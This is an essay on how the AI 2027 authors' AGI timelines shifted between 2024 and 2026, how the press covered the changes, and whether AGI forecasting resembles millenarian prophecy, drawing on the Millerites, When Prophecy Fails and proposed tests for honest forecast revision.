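The table gives both authors' medians for AGI, which the team now equates with TED-AI, its milestone for matching top human experts.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Model or definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | Before the team's first timelines model |
| December 2024 – January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 | Lifland has seen early versions of the first model |
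| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | First model, published with the scenario; Kokotajlo's date is for the "intelligence explosion" |
| July – August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Lifland's date follows corrections to the first model |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Lifland has seen early results from the second model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Second model (the AI Futures Model); AGI explicitly means TED-AI |
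| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Same model with newer METR data |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | Model also uses coding uplift and revenue; forecasts assume that nobody slows AI down |

The April dates are approximate because Kokotajlo and colleagues said only that their TED-AI medians had moved about 1.5 years earlier. Besides the new measurements of time horizons, they were impressed by the commercial success of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which was earning more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. They also gave a little weight to repeated claims by researchers at AI companies that automated AI research was coming soon. The April revision reversed about 60% of the delay in Kokotajlo's median since publication and a little over 40% of the delay in Lifland's.

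The last row is hard to compare with the others. AI Futures Project reported in August that its timelines had become slightly shorter, but at the same time it decided that its dates would assume no deliberate slowdown. That decision alone would move the date earlier for any author who had been allowing for a slowdown, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change reflects new evidence about AI.

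In November 2026, the team gave a 35–65% chance that all white-collar work would be automated before 2028. This forecast doesn't belong in the table because it is for a different milestone, but it implies a median near the end of 2027. After 19 months of revisions in both directions, the team's forecast was again close to the year in the title of AI 2027.

These revisions are small compared with earlier ones. In 2018, Kokotajlo's forecasts implied a median of roughly 2070, and by early 2020 they implied roughly 2050. In 2021, Lifland's median was 2060, though for "transformative AI" rather than AGI, and by the time he wrote the first draft he had moved it more than 20 years closer. The authors now disagree by about four years, down from eleven when they started writing.

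### How the shortening was covered

Several national newspapers covered the lengthening of the timelines, while small AI news sites covered the April shortening. *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) correctly compared Kokotajlo's old median for an automated coder with his new one. Smith's *AI-2027 Authors Accelerate AGI Timelines, Citing Rapid Progress in Agentic Coding*, which its site labels as AI-generated, also reported a change of about 1.5 years. Both articles avoided the mistake that the larger outlets had made in January.

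This is weak evidence of a bias towards stories in which a doomsayer backs down. Only a systematic count of articles could show how much space the large newspapers gave each revision. The two stories were also different kinds of news. In January journalists could write about the end of the world being postponed, while in April the headline figure was for an "automated coder", a milestone few readers would recognise.

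News coverage of the delay continued after Kokotajlo had revised his forecast again. On 12 October 2026, Voss (2026) wrote in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034 in January 2026. He had moved it to December 2030, and by October it was mid-2029 or earlier. The article also contradicts itself, later giving 2034 as his date for superintelligence. Because it discusses scores from a model released only the month before, a reader would have had little reason to suspect that the forecast in the headline was out of date.

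The date was originally a model's forecast for superintelligence, using Lifland's settings. The January stories wrongly attributed it to Kokotajlo, and by October it was being misreported as his median for AGI.

### Whether to name a scenario after a year

Critics of the title argue that most people who hear of *AI 2027* never open it, and will reasonably assume from the title that it predicts these events for 2027. Alexander's one-in-five figure means the team expected 2027 to end without the events in the story. In the critics' view, a team that cared about accuracy should have chosen a later year or left the year out.

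Defenders reply that a useful scenario has to be specific. Lifland said that a vague author is more likely to be right but gives other people less to argue with. He assigned a probability of only about 10–20% to the particular goals the AI has in the story, and included them because the alternative was to say nothing definite. Specific dates are useful for the same reason. If a story never says when the AI learns to code, nobody can work out whether a government would have time to respond.

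The defenders also argue that people needed warning, because a one-in-five chance of something this dangerous within three years would justify a lot of preparation, just as people insure their houses against fires that probably won't happen. They add that a later year in the title might have suggested there was no hurry. Lifland thinks, based on his impression rather than a survey, that many readers came away believing AGI could arrive quickly, which was what the team wanted to get across. He has also said that the team didn't explicitly choose 2027 to help the story spread.

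These are good reasons to set a scenario in 2027, but much weaker reasons to put the year in the title. The authors could have changed the title and kept every date in the story. The warning also depends on readers understanding that 2027 is an early possibility, and the January headlines show how easily people took it for a confident prediction. A later year would have only partly solved this. "AI 2031" would have matched Lifland's median, but people would still have read it as a predicted date, and it would have misrepresented Kokotajlo's view.

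A simpler remedy would have been to publish the scenario with the three-sentence note that the team added to the introduction in November 2025. Everything in the note about 2027 was already true in April. It wouldn't have helped people who saw only the title, but journalists would have had the distinction between mode and median before they needed it.

The defenders can still ask whether a scenario with a more cautious title would have reached the vice president, and nobody knows. The team kept naming scenarios after years. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040*, which, Axios reports, proposes ways to delay superintelligence until 2040. The year in that title is a goal, not a forecast. Anyone who reads the two titles the same way will conclude that the team now expects superintelligence 13 years later than it did, when its forecasts actually moved earlier in 2026.

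## The comparison with millenarian movements

In January 2026, newspapers reported that a "doomsayer" had postponed the end of humanity, describing an AI forecast in the language of religious prophecy. Scholars of religion had already been making this comparison, more carefully, for decades. Some critics of the AI industry now treat the resemblance as a reason to disregard AGI forecasts, but justifying that conclusion takes much more evidence than showing the resemblance.

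The word "millenarian" refers to the thousand-year kingdom of the saints in the Book of Revelation. Historians also use it more broadly for the hope of a sudden and radical improvement of life on Earth. Svenungsson warns in *Millenarianism* that scholars use the term in varying and often ambiguous ways, so any exact definition is partly a choice.

### Cohn's five features

The best-known definition of millenarian movements comes from the historian Norman Cohn. *The Pursuit of the Millennium* (Cohn, 1957) describes movements in medieval Europe whose members expected a salvation that would be collective, terrestrial, imminent, total and miraculous.

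Salvation is collective when the faithful expect to enjoy it as a group. AGI's effects would be collective in a wider sense, because a cure for cancer would also work on people who had never believed in AGI, and an AI that killed everybody would also kill the people who predicted it. Most AGI stories therefore have no chosen people. Thelot (2026) disagrees in *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, arguing that only those who can afford the technology will upload their minds or leave the planet. That is a fair worry about inequality, but wealth rather than belief would determine who was saved, so rich sceptics would be included.

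Cohn's medieval believers expected their kingdom on Earth, and most AGI stories are also set there, whether they end well or badly. Uploaded minds and space colonies fit less easily. Later scholars have relaxed the requirement that salvation be earthly. CenSAMM's *Millenarianism* (2021), an article from a research centre on such movements, describes Catherine Wessinger's influential definition, in which salvation can be earthly, heavenly or a mixture. Wessinger also counts secular groups, such as UFO movements that expect extraterrestrials to intervene.

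"Imminent" meant that salvation would come both soon and suddenly. *AI 2027* meets both conditions. A researcher who gives full automation of labour a 50% chance by 2116 meets neither, and someone who expects AGI in 2030, followed by decades of slow adoption, meets only the first.

A transformation is total, in the millenarian sense, if it brings perfection rather than just improvement. Ray Kurzweil comes close to predicting this. He expects people to merge with machines and intelligence to eventually spread through the universe. Dario Amodei's hopes in *Machines of Loving Grace* are large but more ordinary. He thinks AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, and in the same essay he criticizes AI leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation. Defining AGI as a system that can do most economically valuable work does not imply perfection.

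The catastrophic version has a different problem. Extinction is total, but it isn't salvation, which is what Cohn was defining. Religious catastrophes usually clear the way for a better world, but no better world follows for the people who die in the worse ending of *AI 2027*. *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism*, Susannah Crockford's entry in CDAMM, a scholarly dictionary of apocalyptic movements, avoids this problem with a looser definition that covers technology bringing either a golden age or the destruction of humanity.

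Cohn's last feature, "miraculous", is the hardest to find in AGI forecasting. He meant that supernatural agencies would bring about salvation, or at least help. AGI forecasters expect engineers to do it with chips and electricity, and Crockford points out in the CDAMM entry that the idea depends on human minds obeying the laws of physics. Stretching "miraculous" to cover any power that nobody yet understands would make it too broad, since in 1750 it would have included radio. The sociologist Yonina Talmon, writing in the 1960s, used "ultimate" in her definition where Cohn had "miraculous", which means a secular movement can qualify.

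Kurzweil's singularity is the best match, although his date of 2045 was forty years away when he published it. *AI 2027*'s worse ending has the speed and scale of a millenarian story but no salvation. On its own, the claim that machines have an even chance of doing most paid work by 2050 has hardly any of the five features.

### What the scholars studied

The historian David Noble made the broadest case, in *The Religion of Technology* (1997). He argued that medieval monks began to see the mechanical arts as a way to recover the perfection that Adam lost in the Fall, and that Western inventors never entirely gave up this hope. He traced it through Francis Bacon to the twentieth-century engineers who worked on nuclear weapons, spaceflight, AI and genetic engineering.

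In a 2008 article, Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared popular science books on AI by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In both, people feel alienated from the present world and expect a complete break in history, after which they will live in a new world with purified bodies (virtual ones, for Moravec and Kurzweil). In the AI books, evolution rather than God guarantees that this will happen. Geraci also found that the ancient writers thought the present world was evil, while Moravec and Kurzweil think it is ignorant and inadequate.

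Crockford's entry draws on Geraci and extends the category to eugenics, cryonics and the search for biological immortality. It is more reliable about religion than about forecasts. Crockford says that surveys in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) put human-level AI 80 to 90 years away, but the book's combined survey gave a 50% chance of it arriving by 2040.

The anthropologist Beth Singler observed believers in person. One of her two examples was a two-day transhumanist conference in Britain in March 2016, attended by about 60 people. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. One speaker called for "phasing out suffering" by redesigning human beings, and others expected our descendants to leave Earth, which they saw as disposable. When Singler suggested to a discussion group that their search for the ultimate good sounded rather like talk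 about God, its members strongly denied it.

Her other example was LessWrong, an online forum about rationality that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded. In 2010 a member called Roko argued there that a future superintelligence might punish everyone who had known it was possible but hadn't helped build it. Yudkowsky banned the topic and wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to some readers. Members noticed the resemblance to Pascal's wager, and some said they had already heard the idea in Sunday school. The episode shows that an argument about AI can frighten people much as the idea of hell does. It is weak evidence of what most members believed, since one member wrote the post and the founder suppressed it.

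James Hughes, a sociologist who is himself a transhumanist, was more interested in how such hopes distort people's judgement. In a chapter of the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, he described the errors that millennial thinking makes people prone to, including utopianism, fatalism and the conviction that a small group will save the world. But he thought it could also do some good by pushing slow institutions to deal with real dangers.

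In the most recent of these accounts, *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, the journalist Heaven (2025) argues that belief in AGI involves magical thinking, a search for hidden truths and a wish for transcendence, and that it diverts money and attention from real problems. "Conspiracy theory" is an odd name for this, because conspiracy theorists usually accuse somebody of plotting in secret, whereas AI companies announce their plans to build AGI at press events. The label makes more sense as a description of how people hold the belief.

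None of these writers studied a representative group of people who forecast AI:

| Account | Material | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Noble | Writings by theologians, scientists and engineers over a thousand years | Inventors with no religious motive, and most of the world outside the West |
| Geraci | Popular books; for a 2010 book, also time at a robotics institute and among users of the virtual world Second Life | Forecasters who promise no new world |
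| CDAMM | Futurists' books, press reports and other scholars' work | People who expect AGI to be an ordinary, if powerful, technology |
| Singler | One conference, one forum and some public posts | Most professional AI researchers |
| Hughes | Published predictions, history and psychology | Ordinary forecasters, so he can't say how often they make the errors he lists |
| Heaven | Journalism about the AI industry and the history of the idea | Researchers who expect AGI and have no wish to transcend anything |

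### Shared form

People who compare AGI with a millenarian movement may mean only that the two stories have the same form, or they may mean that the AGI story descends from the religious one, or that AGI forecasts are false or unreliable because of the likeness. Writers often move from one claim to the next, although each needs its own evidence.

Thelot gives the most detailed version of the claim about form, using a template of six stages. In this template, the world is in a bad state, a prophet warns of what is coming, and a time of trials follows. Humanity's survival is then uncertain until a higher power intervenes and a perfect age begins. In the AI version, the researchers who work out how to make a superintelligence share human values take the role of the higher power.

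This template is flexible enough to fit many stories. Thelot gives a secular example of the fifth stage, in which scientists work out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. If astronomers found a real asteroid on course for Earth, their warning would also fit most of the template, even though the danger was real.

To show that AGI forecasts have a distinctively millenarian form, a researcher would have to list the features of that form in advance and have readers score a mix of texts for them. The mix should include surveys, timeline models and Kurzweil's writing, along with warnings about pandemics and confident predictions about nuclear fusion. Geraci's comparison would probably hold for the authors he chose. We don't know whether it would hold for forecasters in general, because the people who have made the comparison chose their texts for being striking.

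### Historical descent

Anyone who claims that one belief descends from another needs to show how it was passed on. Cohn made such a claim in his book, which, according to the British Academy's *Norman Rufus Colin Cohn*, traced the apocalyptic beliefs of Nazis and Communists to medieval heresy. Noble can show the connection where inventors wrote about their religious motives. Few AGI forecasters have written about such motives, and the term "singularity" reached them through physics. CDAMM traces the term to cosmology and to a conversation about accelerating technology that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958.

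People can inherit a story without knowing it. In LessWrong's 2016 survey, 84% of those who answered the question held no religious views, but only 30% came from families without a religion. Many respondents had therefore grown up around religious stories, even if they no longer believed them. The same is true of many atheists who never think about AI, so the figures would be better evidence if the survey had a comparison group.

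The form also turns up in many parts of the world. Scholars have found structural similarities between medieval Christian heresies, the ghost dances of Native Americans and the cargo cults of Melanesia. If people everywhere invent such stories when life changes quickly, the likeness between AGI and Revelation doesn't require descent. (Missionaries had reached many of these places first, though, which makes independent invention hard to prove too.)

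A comparison between cultures offers a better test. Geraci argued that robots are more warmly received in Japan partly because in Shinto and Buddhism anything, including a machine, can share in the sacred. The Japanese roboticist Ichiro Kato imagined a society in which people, robots and cyborgs cooperate. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia collectively gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America. If the expectation of AGI came from Christian culture, we might expect the researchers from Asia to give later dates instead.

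"Asia" is a crude proxy for religious background, and AI researchers everywhere read some of the same books, but this evidence still counts against the idea that people expect AGI soon because of a Christian inheritance. It doesn't rule out the narrower claim that Western writers use Christian images to describe what comes after AGI, for which Noble and Geraci have a good case.

### From resemblance to falsehood

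Thelot concludes that the similarities make AI warnings "of less concern in the making of policy" and more interesting as an expression of ancient anxieties. This doesn't follow, because a belief can resemble a religious one, or even have a religious source, and still be right.

The Big Bang theory is a good example from physics. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe had begun from a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest. Some physicists distrusted the theory partly because it resembled the creation story in Genesis. The resemblance was real, and they could plausibly guess that his religion had inspired the theory. In the 1960s, radio astronomers found the faint radiation that a hot early universe would have left behind, and Lemaître's being a priest no longer mattered to the argument.

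The origins of a forecast matter in one situation, when the forecaster would have predicted AGI by 2030 regardless of the evidence. Her prediction then gives us no information about AI, and we should go back to what we thought before we heard it. To conclude this about her, we need evidence such as a record of ignoring results that went against her. Disregarding her prediction leaves the probability of AGI where the other evidence had put it.

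Critics can appeal to past failures instead. A reviewer of one of Cohn's later books in The New York Review of Books wrote of apocalyptic movements' "melancholy record of 100 percent failure to come true". Thelot cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for the apocalypse. Most of those dates came from religious texts, so they say little about dates that come from measurements of computers. Nobody could have compiled the list if one of its predictions of human extinction had been right, either. (This second point doesn't rescue failed predictions of AGI itself, since people could survive its arrival and write it down.)

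A forecast's resemblance to failed millenarian predictions can still be evidence against it, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often true forecasts look millenarian too. Suppose a reader gives a forecast of some enormous change a 20% chance of being right, and then notices that it looks millenarian. If 60% of false forecasts of enormous change look that way and 30% of true ones do, her estimate should fall to 11%. If 50% of true ones do, it should fall only to 17%. Nobody has collected the real percentages. She also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If she gave the forecast only 20% because it described something sudden and total, she has already used two of Cohn's features.

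Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* avoids probabilities altogether. The article came out in autumn 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI might kill everyone, and his former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of that happening within a decade above 10%. It argues that the real answer to them concerns "the framing" rather than the numbers. In this account, the industry has exploited a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines and a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. This may well explain why interviewers are so easily awed. But a minister who accepts all of it still needs to know whether 10% should be 1% or 0.001%, which requires discussing the numbers.

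The label "millenarian" deserves some suspicion, because applying it to people has long been a way to avoid answering their complaints. For centuries England's rulers remembered John Ball, a priest who took part in the uprising of 1381, as a devilish threat to the realm.

### Climate change and nuclear war

Defenders of AGI forecasts point out that we take other warnings of the same form seriously. Since 1947 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has used a clock close to midnight to show the danger of nuclear war. As in millenarian prophecies, a nuclear war would be sudden, would happen on Earth and could affect everybody, but the weapons exist regardless of that resemblance.

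An undergraduate in philosophy and religious studies answered this reply in a 2022 essay that compared the claims of evangelicals, climate scientists and AI researchers. The student was arguing against Toby Ord, who had put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about 10% for AI and 0.1% for climate change. The student said that claims about AI resemble those of evangelicals much more than those of climate scientists, for two main reasons.

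First, climate modeling has a better record than AI research. Of 17 projections from older climate models, all correctly predicted warming and ten matched the observed rate. In AI, James Lighthill's 1973 report for the British government found that most people in the field were disappointed by the previous 25 years, and Japan spent $850 million on its Fifth Generation computer project, which ended in 1992 having achieved little.

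The second reason is how the change is supposed to happen. Climate scientists describe known causes that keep working as they do now, so more carbon dioxide causes more warming. Evangelicals and believers in a singularity expect history to end abruptly and something else to begin.

A reader who had worked on climate for almost ten years objected that the essay held climate and AI risk to different standards. Environmentalism also has a well-studied apocalyptic streak. In both fields, many intermediate predictions have come true, such as rising temperatures and rising AI test scores, but the apocalypse has not happened. Another reader listed recent cases in which AI had beaten expectations. The student hadn't known about them and agreed that they made AI risk somewhat more credible.

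The argument from the record has weakened since then, because in recent years forecasters have more often been too cautious about AI than too bold. The argument about a break in history has held up better. Trends in computing power or task length are continuous, like the climate scientists' curves, and people can check them. What happens once AI does most AI research is much less certain, and forecasts about it depend heavily on judgement. So the student's objection has little force against a forecast that AI will be able to do office work by 2032, but considerably more against a forecast of what the world will look like eighteen months later.

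AGI forecasters also say that, unlike prophets, they revise their dates. Revision alone proves little, since the Millerites, an American movement of the 1840s that calculated the year of Christ's return from the Bible, revised their date too. A better sign that a forecast differs from prophecy is that new measurements can move it in either direction. A forecaster who only moves the date to just beyond the present is harder to distinguish from a prophet. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for AGI later during 2025 and earlier again in April 2026, and he gave reasons that critics could check.

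### Researchers and committed communities

A millenarian movement is a group of people as well as a set of beliefs. Its members meet, share a language and expect things of one another, as people in parts of the AI world do. LessWrong has its own jargon and well-known figures, and its membership overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Effective altruists can pledge at least 10% of their income for the rest of their working lives, which Singler compares to a tithe. Some of them give to organisations that work on AI risk.

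The thousands of researchers who answer AI Impacts' surveys have much less in common. They needn't have met, and they disagree widely about when AGI will arrive. They are also unsure whether the outcome will be good, which would be unusual in a millenarian sect. In the 2023 survey, 68% thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, yet 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as human extinction. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

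Surveys show that neither Singler's conference nor Kurzweil's books represent everyone who expects AGI. They can't rule out millennial habits of thought among these researchers, since such habits may spread well beyond the communities where they are strongest. A critic who wants to dismiss the survey dates has to find fault with the surveys themselves, which have many flaws.

Hughes's list of errors is more useful as a check on individual forecasters, including sceptical ones. A forecaster who considers only paradise or extinction should ask why she has left out disappointing or mixed outcomes, such as AI curing some diseases and ruining some professions, both later than expected. A sceptic who is certain that little will change could ask whether she has looked at the measurements or is only reacting to the preacherly tone of the people who quote them.

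## What happens when a predicted date passes

If AGI forecasting were a millenarian movement, its members should react as millenarians do when a predicted date passes. In the popular account, millenarians find an excuse and then preach harder than before. That account comes largely from a 1956 psychology book whose main case has not held up well, though one of its historical examples, the Millerites of the 1840s, is well documented.

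### The Millerites

William Miller, a farmer and Baptist lay preacher in rural New York, calculated the date of Christ's return from a verse in the Book of Daniel, which says that after 2,300 days "shall the sanctuary be cleansed". He read each day as a year, the sanctuary as the Earth or the church, and the cleansing as the fire that would accompany Christ's return. He started counting in 457 BC, when the Persian king Artaxerxes issued a decree about restoring Jerusalem:

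2,300 − 457 = 1843

The Bible records four such decrees, from 536 to 444 BC, so choosing a different one could have put the end as early as the 1760s or as late as the 1850s. Miller's choice was attractive because it made a second prophecy, of 490 years, end in AD 33, when he believed Jesus had died.

William Miller first predicted that Christ would return "about 1843". He later narrowed this to the twelve months ending on 21 March 1844, and when they passed he briefly adopted 18 April. When that date passed too, he told his followers "I confess my error", but said he still believed the day was near.

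The exact date came from Samuel Snow, a preacher. He argued that Christ would return on the Day of Atonement, the tenth day of the seventh month, because the high priest in ancient Jerusalem cleansed the sanctuary on that day. In 1844 it fell on 22 October by the calendar of the Karaite Jews, though most Jews had observed it in September. The year also fitted better than 1843, because there was no year zero, so 2,300 full years from 457 BC end in 1844.

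Snow presented the date at a camp meeting in New Hampshire in August. It spread within weeks through the movement's existing newspapers and circuit of camp meetings. Miller accepted it only in early October, after many of his followers had.

Some Millerites gave away their possessions. When 22 October passed, children taunted them in the street, and somebody burned down one of their churches in Ithaca, New York. They reacted in very different ways:

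- Many gave up the belief. Some went back to their old churches, and a substantial number joined the Shakers.
- Some set new dates, including April, July and October 1845.
- Miller and others admitted that the date was wrong but went on expecting Christ soon.
- Some kept the date and changed the event. One group decided that Christ had returned invisibly. Another, around Hiram Edson, decided that the sanctuary was in heaven and that Christ had begun to cleanse it on 22 October. Members of Edson's group helped to found the Seventh-day Adventist Church in 1863.

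### *When Prophecy Fails*

The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter studied a much smaller group for *When Prophecy Fails* (1956). Its leader, Dorothy Martin, was a housewife near Chicago who believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. According to the messages, a great flood would come on 21 December 1954, and flying saucers would rescue the believers beforehand. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State's student health centre, and his wife Lillian.

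The psychologists and several paid observers joined the group, pretending to be believers. They wanted to test a prediction that people will hold a refuted belief more firmly, and recruit harder, under five conditions:

1. They hold the belief with deep conviction, and it affects what they do.
2. They have taken some important step for it that is hard to undo.
3. The belief is specific enough for events to refute it.
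4. Those events happen, and the believers recognise that they have happened.
5. Other believers support them.

Laughead, for example, lost his job that December for promoting the prophecy so aggressively. Somebody in his position finds it painful to admit a mistake, and each new convert makes the belief look more reasonable.

In the book's account, the group had done little recruiting and turned away most reporters before the flood was due. No saucer came. Early on 21 December, Martin wrote down a new message saying that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members then began contacting newspapers themselves. A year later, Festinger used the case in his book on cognitive dissonance, the theory that people find conflicting beliefs uncomfortable and change something to reduce the discomfort.

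### Kelly's archival challenge

In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) compared the book with Festinger's papers, some of them newly unsealed, and concluded that the book's central claims were false and that its authors knew it.

There is strong evidence that the group had recruited before the date. In August 1954 Laughead wrote to more than fifty editors and publishers. The book says that apparently none of them printed the letter, but Kelly found it in a magazine's September issue. The researchers' notes describe members "pounding" five teenage visitors with the message that they were among the elect. The book also treats similar visits differently. In early December Martin lectured a cemetery-plot salesman for over an hour, which the book places in a period of little recruiting. On 18 December she lectured an Air Force sergeant for an hour and a half, and the book presents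 this as an example of how hard the group was now working to win converts.

The observers also influenced the group. They made up about a third of its members, according to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, and Riecken let people believe that he had a special spiritual rank. On the crucial night he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. Laughead followed, and Riecken asked for help with his own doubts. "I can't afford to doubt," Laughead told him. Riecken went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin cheered up and wrote the message about the cancelled flood, though nobody can know what she would have written without him.

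Kelly's case that the believers quickly abandoned the prophecy is weaker. The group broke up within weeks, an observer who visited on Christmas Day saw no recruiting, and Martin never defended the prediction in 24 volumes of later teachings. But Kelly found no record that the Laugheads ever recanted. Martin's supposed recantation was a remark that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and Laughead suggested that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted". These remarks sound more like reinterpretations of the prophecy, similar to Edson's heavenly sanctuary, than admissions of error.

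The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Kelly should have paid more attention to how the leaders' belief in UFOs deepened after Martin's prophecy failed. Kelly argues in the paper that only belief in the prophecy counts, since its failure didn't refute UFOs in general. Kelly is right. A disappointed Millerite could likewise reasonably remain a Christian.

The psychologists Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones defended the wider theory of cognitive dissonance after *The New Yorker* questioned it. In a passage that *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* quotes, they say that many studies support the theory, and that Festinger never claimed that beliefs always grow stronger after a failure or stay stronger. The theory doesn't depend on one group in Chicago, but Festinger and his co-authors thought Martin's most committed followers met all five conditions for the effect, so it should have been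 clear there if anywhere. Some of the laboratory evidence has also weakened. In a 2024 replication across 39 laboratories, people who felt free to refuse to write an essay against their own views changed their minds no more than people who were told to write it.

A commenter on *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a LessWrong discussion, pointed out that if Kelly is right, the psychologists are a good example of their own theory, because their prediction failed and they then won converts to it. Ordinary ambition would explain their behavior equally well.

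### What other groups did

Later researchers mostly did not find the surge in recruiting. In 1962 Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden reported on a Pentecostal group that had gone into shelters to await a nuclear disaster and did not try to win converts after coming out. Kelly also cites a 1983 study of a Baha'i group that became smaller and less enthusiastic after a failed prediction, and two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses in which failed dates hurt recruitment.

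Examples of reinterpretation are easier to find. *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* (Melton, 1985) describes the Universal Link, a network of groups that expected a visible atomic event by Christmas 1967. Nothing happened, and within a year one member was writing that there had been a great outpouring of cosmic energy that outsiders couldn't see. Melton calls this "spiritualization" and considers it the usual response.

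After a prediction fails, setting a new date is riskier for a group than claiming that the event happened invisibly. In 1814 the English prophet Joanna Southcott, aged 64, announced that she would give birth to a divine child. She died without giving birth, and a follower, George Turner, said the child had gone straight to heaven. Turner then predicted that the child would return in 1820. When that didn't happen, he lost his credibility to a rival who said the child would return after an indefinite period of testing.

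Scholars disagree about how often groups survive a failed prediction. Melton thinks that times of testing tend to strengthen them. He ridicules the claim in *When Prophecy Fails* that the Millerites had virtually disappeared by spring 1845, since they had several million successors in his own day. Dawson (1999) reviewed many cases and also concluded that many groups survive, though for more complicated reasons than Festinger gave. Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, replies that the most common outcome is that the group ends, and that the literature suffers from survivorship bias.

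That bias could easily be large. Suppose 100 groups see a prophecy fail and 80 of them dissolve. If scholars hear about all 20 survivors but only one in ten of the 80 that dissolved, they will study 28 groups and find that 71% survived. Some of the groups reported as survivors may not have survived. Of the five that Melton offered, Kelly found that two had dissolved immediately, one had lost many members, and one had left no trace anyone could check.

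Kelly also argues that groups do better if their prophecy comes from a widely accepted authority such as the Bible rather than from a leader's private revelations. This fits the Millerites, who still had the rest of Christianity to believe in after October 1844.

Only a fairly modest version of the theory remains. Some committed people keep a belief after its date has passed, usually by reinterpreting the prediction. Groups don't normally recruit harder, and many end. We therefore can't assume that AGI forecasters will hold on to their forecasts when their dates pass, and we need to look at what they do.

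### A missed date is not always a failed prophecy

If a calibrated forecaster gives each of several events a 20% chance of happening by a certain year, about four in five of them should not happen by then. When the year passes without one of these events, the outcome she thought most likely has occurred, so she has no failed prediction to explain. Snow's followers could not defend themselves this way because they had been certain of their prediction.

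The table compares forecasters who gave an event different chances with a sceptic who gave it 5%. The last column shows the sceptic's 95% chance of a miss divided by each forecaster's chance of a miss.

| Chance given to the event | Chance of a miss | How strongly a miss favours the sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 1.2 to 1 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.9 to 1 |
| 90% | 10% | 9.5 to 1 |
| 99% | 1% | 95 to 1 |

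*AI 2027* will lose very little credibility if 2027 ends without superintelligence, because Scott Alexander described it as having about a one-in-five chance of being too slow. A miss would count more against the AI Futures Project's later forecast of a 35–65% chance that AI can automate all white-collar work before 2028.

A forecaster can't use this defence indefinitely. If she gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within the next year, and repeats this every year for ten years, her figures imply only an 11% chance that AGI doesn't arrive in that time (0.8^10). She also needs to have published the 20% beforehand. Someone who announces a date and mentions the other 80% only after it has passed is doing much the same as Edson.

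### Four tests

The religious cases suggest four things to look for when somebody changes a forecast:

| Question | Belief protection | Ordinary revision |
|---|---|---|
| Did the forecaster write down what would count? | Edson moved the sanctuary to heaven after the date had passed | The criteria stay the same, or change before the result is known |
| Do revisions go both ways? | In 1844 the Millerites moved from March to April to October | New evidence sometimes brings the date closer and sometimes pushes it back |
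| Can outsiders check the explanation? | Only believers could perceive the cosmic energy of 1968 | Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals had ordered more scans than he expected, which anyone can look up |
| Can members disagree cheaply? | Laughead had lost his job and said he had "cut every bridge" | Colleagues publish different forecasts and keep their positions |

A forecaster who revises honestly and passes all four can still be wrong about AGI, and a stubborn one can be right by luck.

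The test of two-way revision needs some care, because a median date naturally moves later as years go by without AGI. It is better to follow the probability of a fixed event, such as AGI by 2035. A forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later:

P(now) = P(good news) × P(event, given good news) + P(bad news) × P(event, given bad news)

If a forecaster now gives a probability of 30%, and thinks there is an even chance that next year's results will raise it to 40%, she should expect it to fall to 20% otherwise. If she expected to end up at 40% whatever the results, she should already be saying 40%.

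A long run of revisions in one direction is a bad sign, even when the dates are getting earlier. AI Impacts' date for high-level machine intelligence has moved earlier in every survey since 2016, and so have Metaculus users' forecasts. This looks more like people reacting too slowly to evidence than people protecting a belief. But if each revision were equally likely to go either way, three in a row would go in the same direction a quarter of the time by chance.

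A forecaster who never revises a prediction is hard to judge. For decades, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind has given 2028 as his median date for AGI. He may have been right from the start, but we can't tell from the date alone whether any evidence would have changed his mind.

### AGI forecasters

The AI Futures Project does well on most of the tests. It has revised its dates in both directions, for reasons that outsiders can check. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo publish different medians on the same website, and the team paid titotal for finding mistakes.

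The project does worst on written criteria, because it defines an automated coder by a hypothetical choice that nobody can observe. In April 2026, when Kokotajlo lowered the task length he required of an automated coder, his predicted date moved earlier, and outsiders could not check which length was right. To his credit, he announced the change before any deadline had passed.

Elon Musk's record looks more like Miller's. In April 2024 and again in January 2026, he said AI smarter than any person was a year or two away, and he named no test for "smarter". Two statements are too few to establish a habit, so what he says at the end of 2027 will be more informative.

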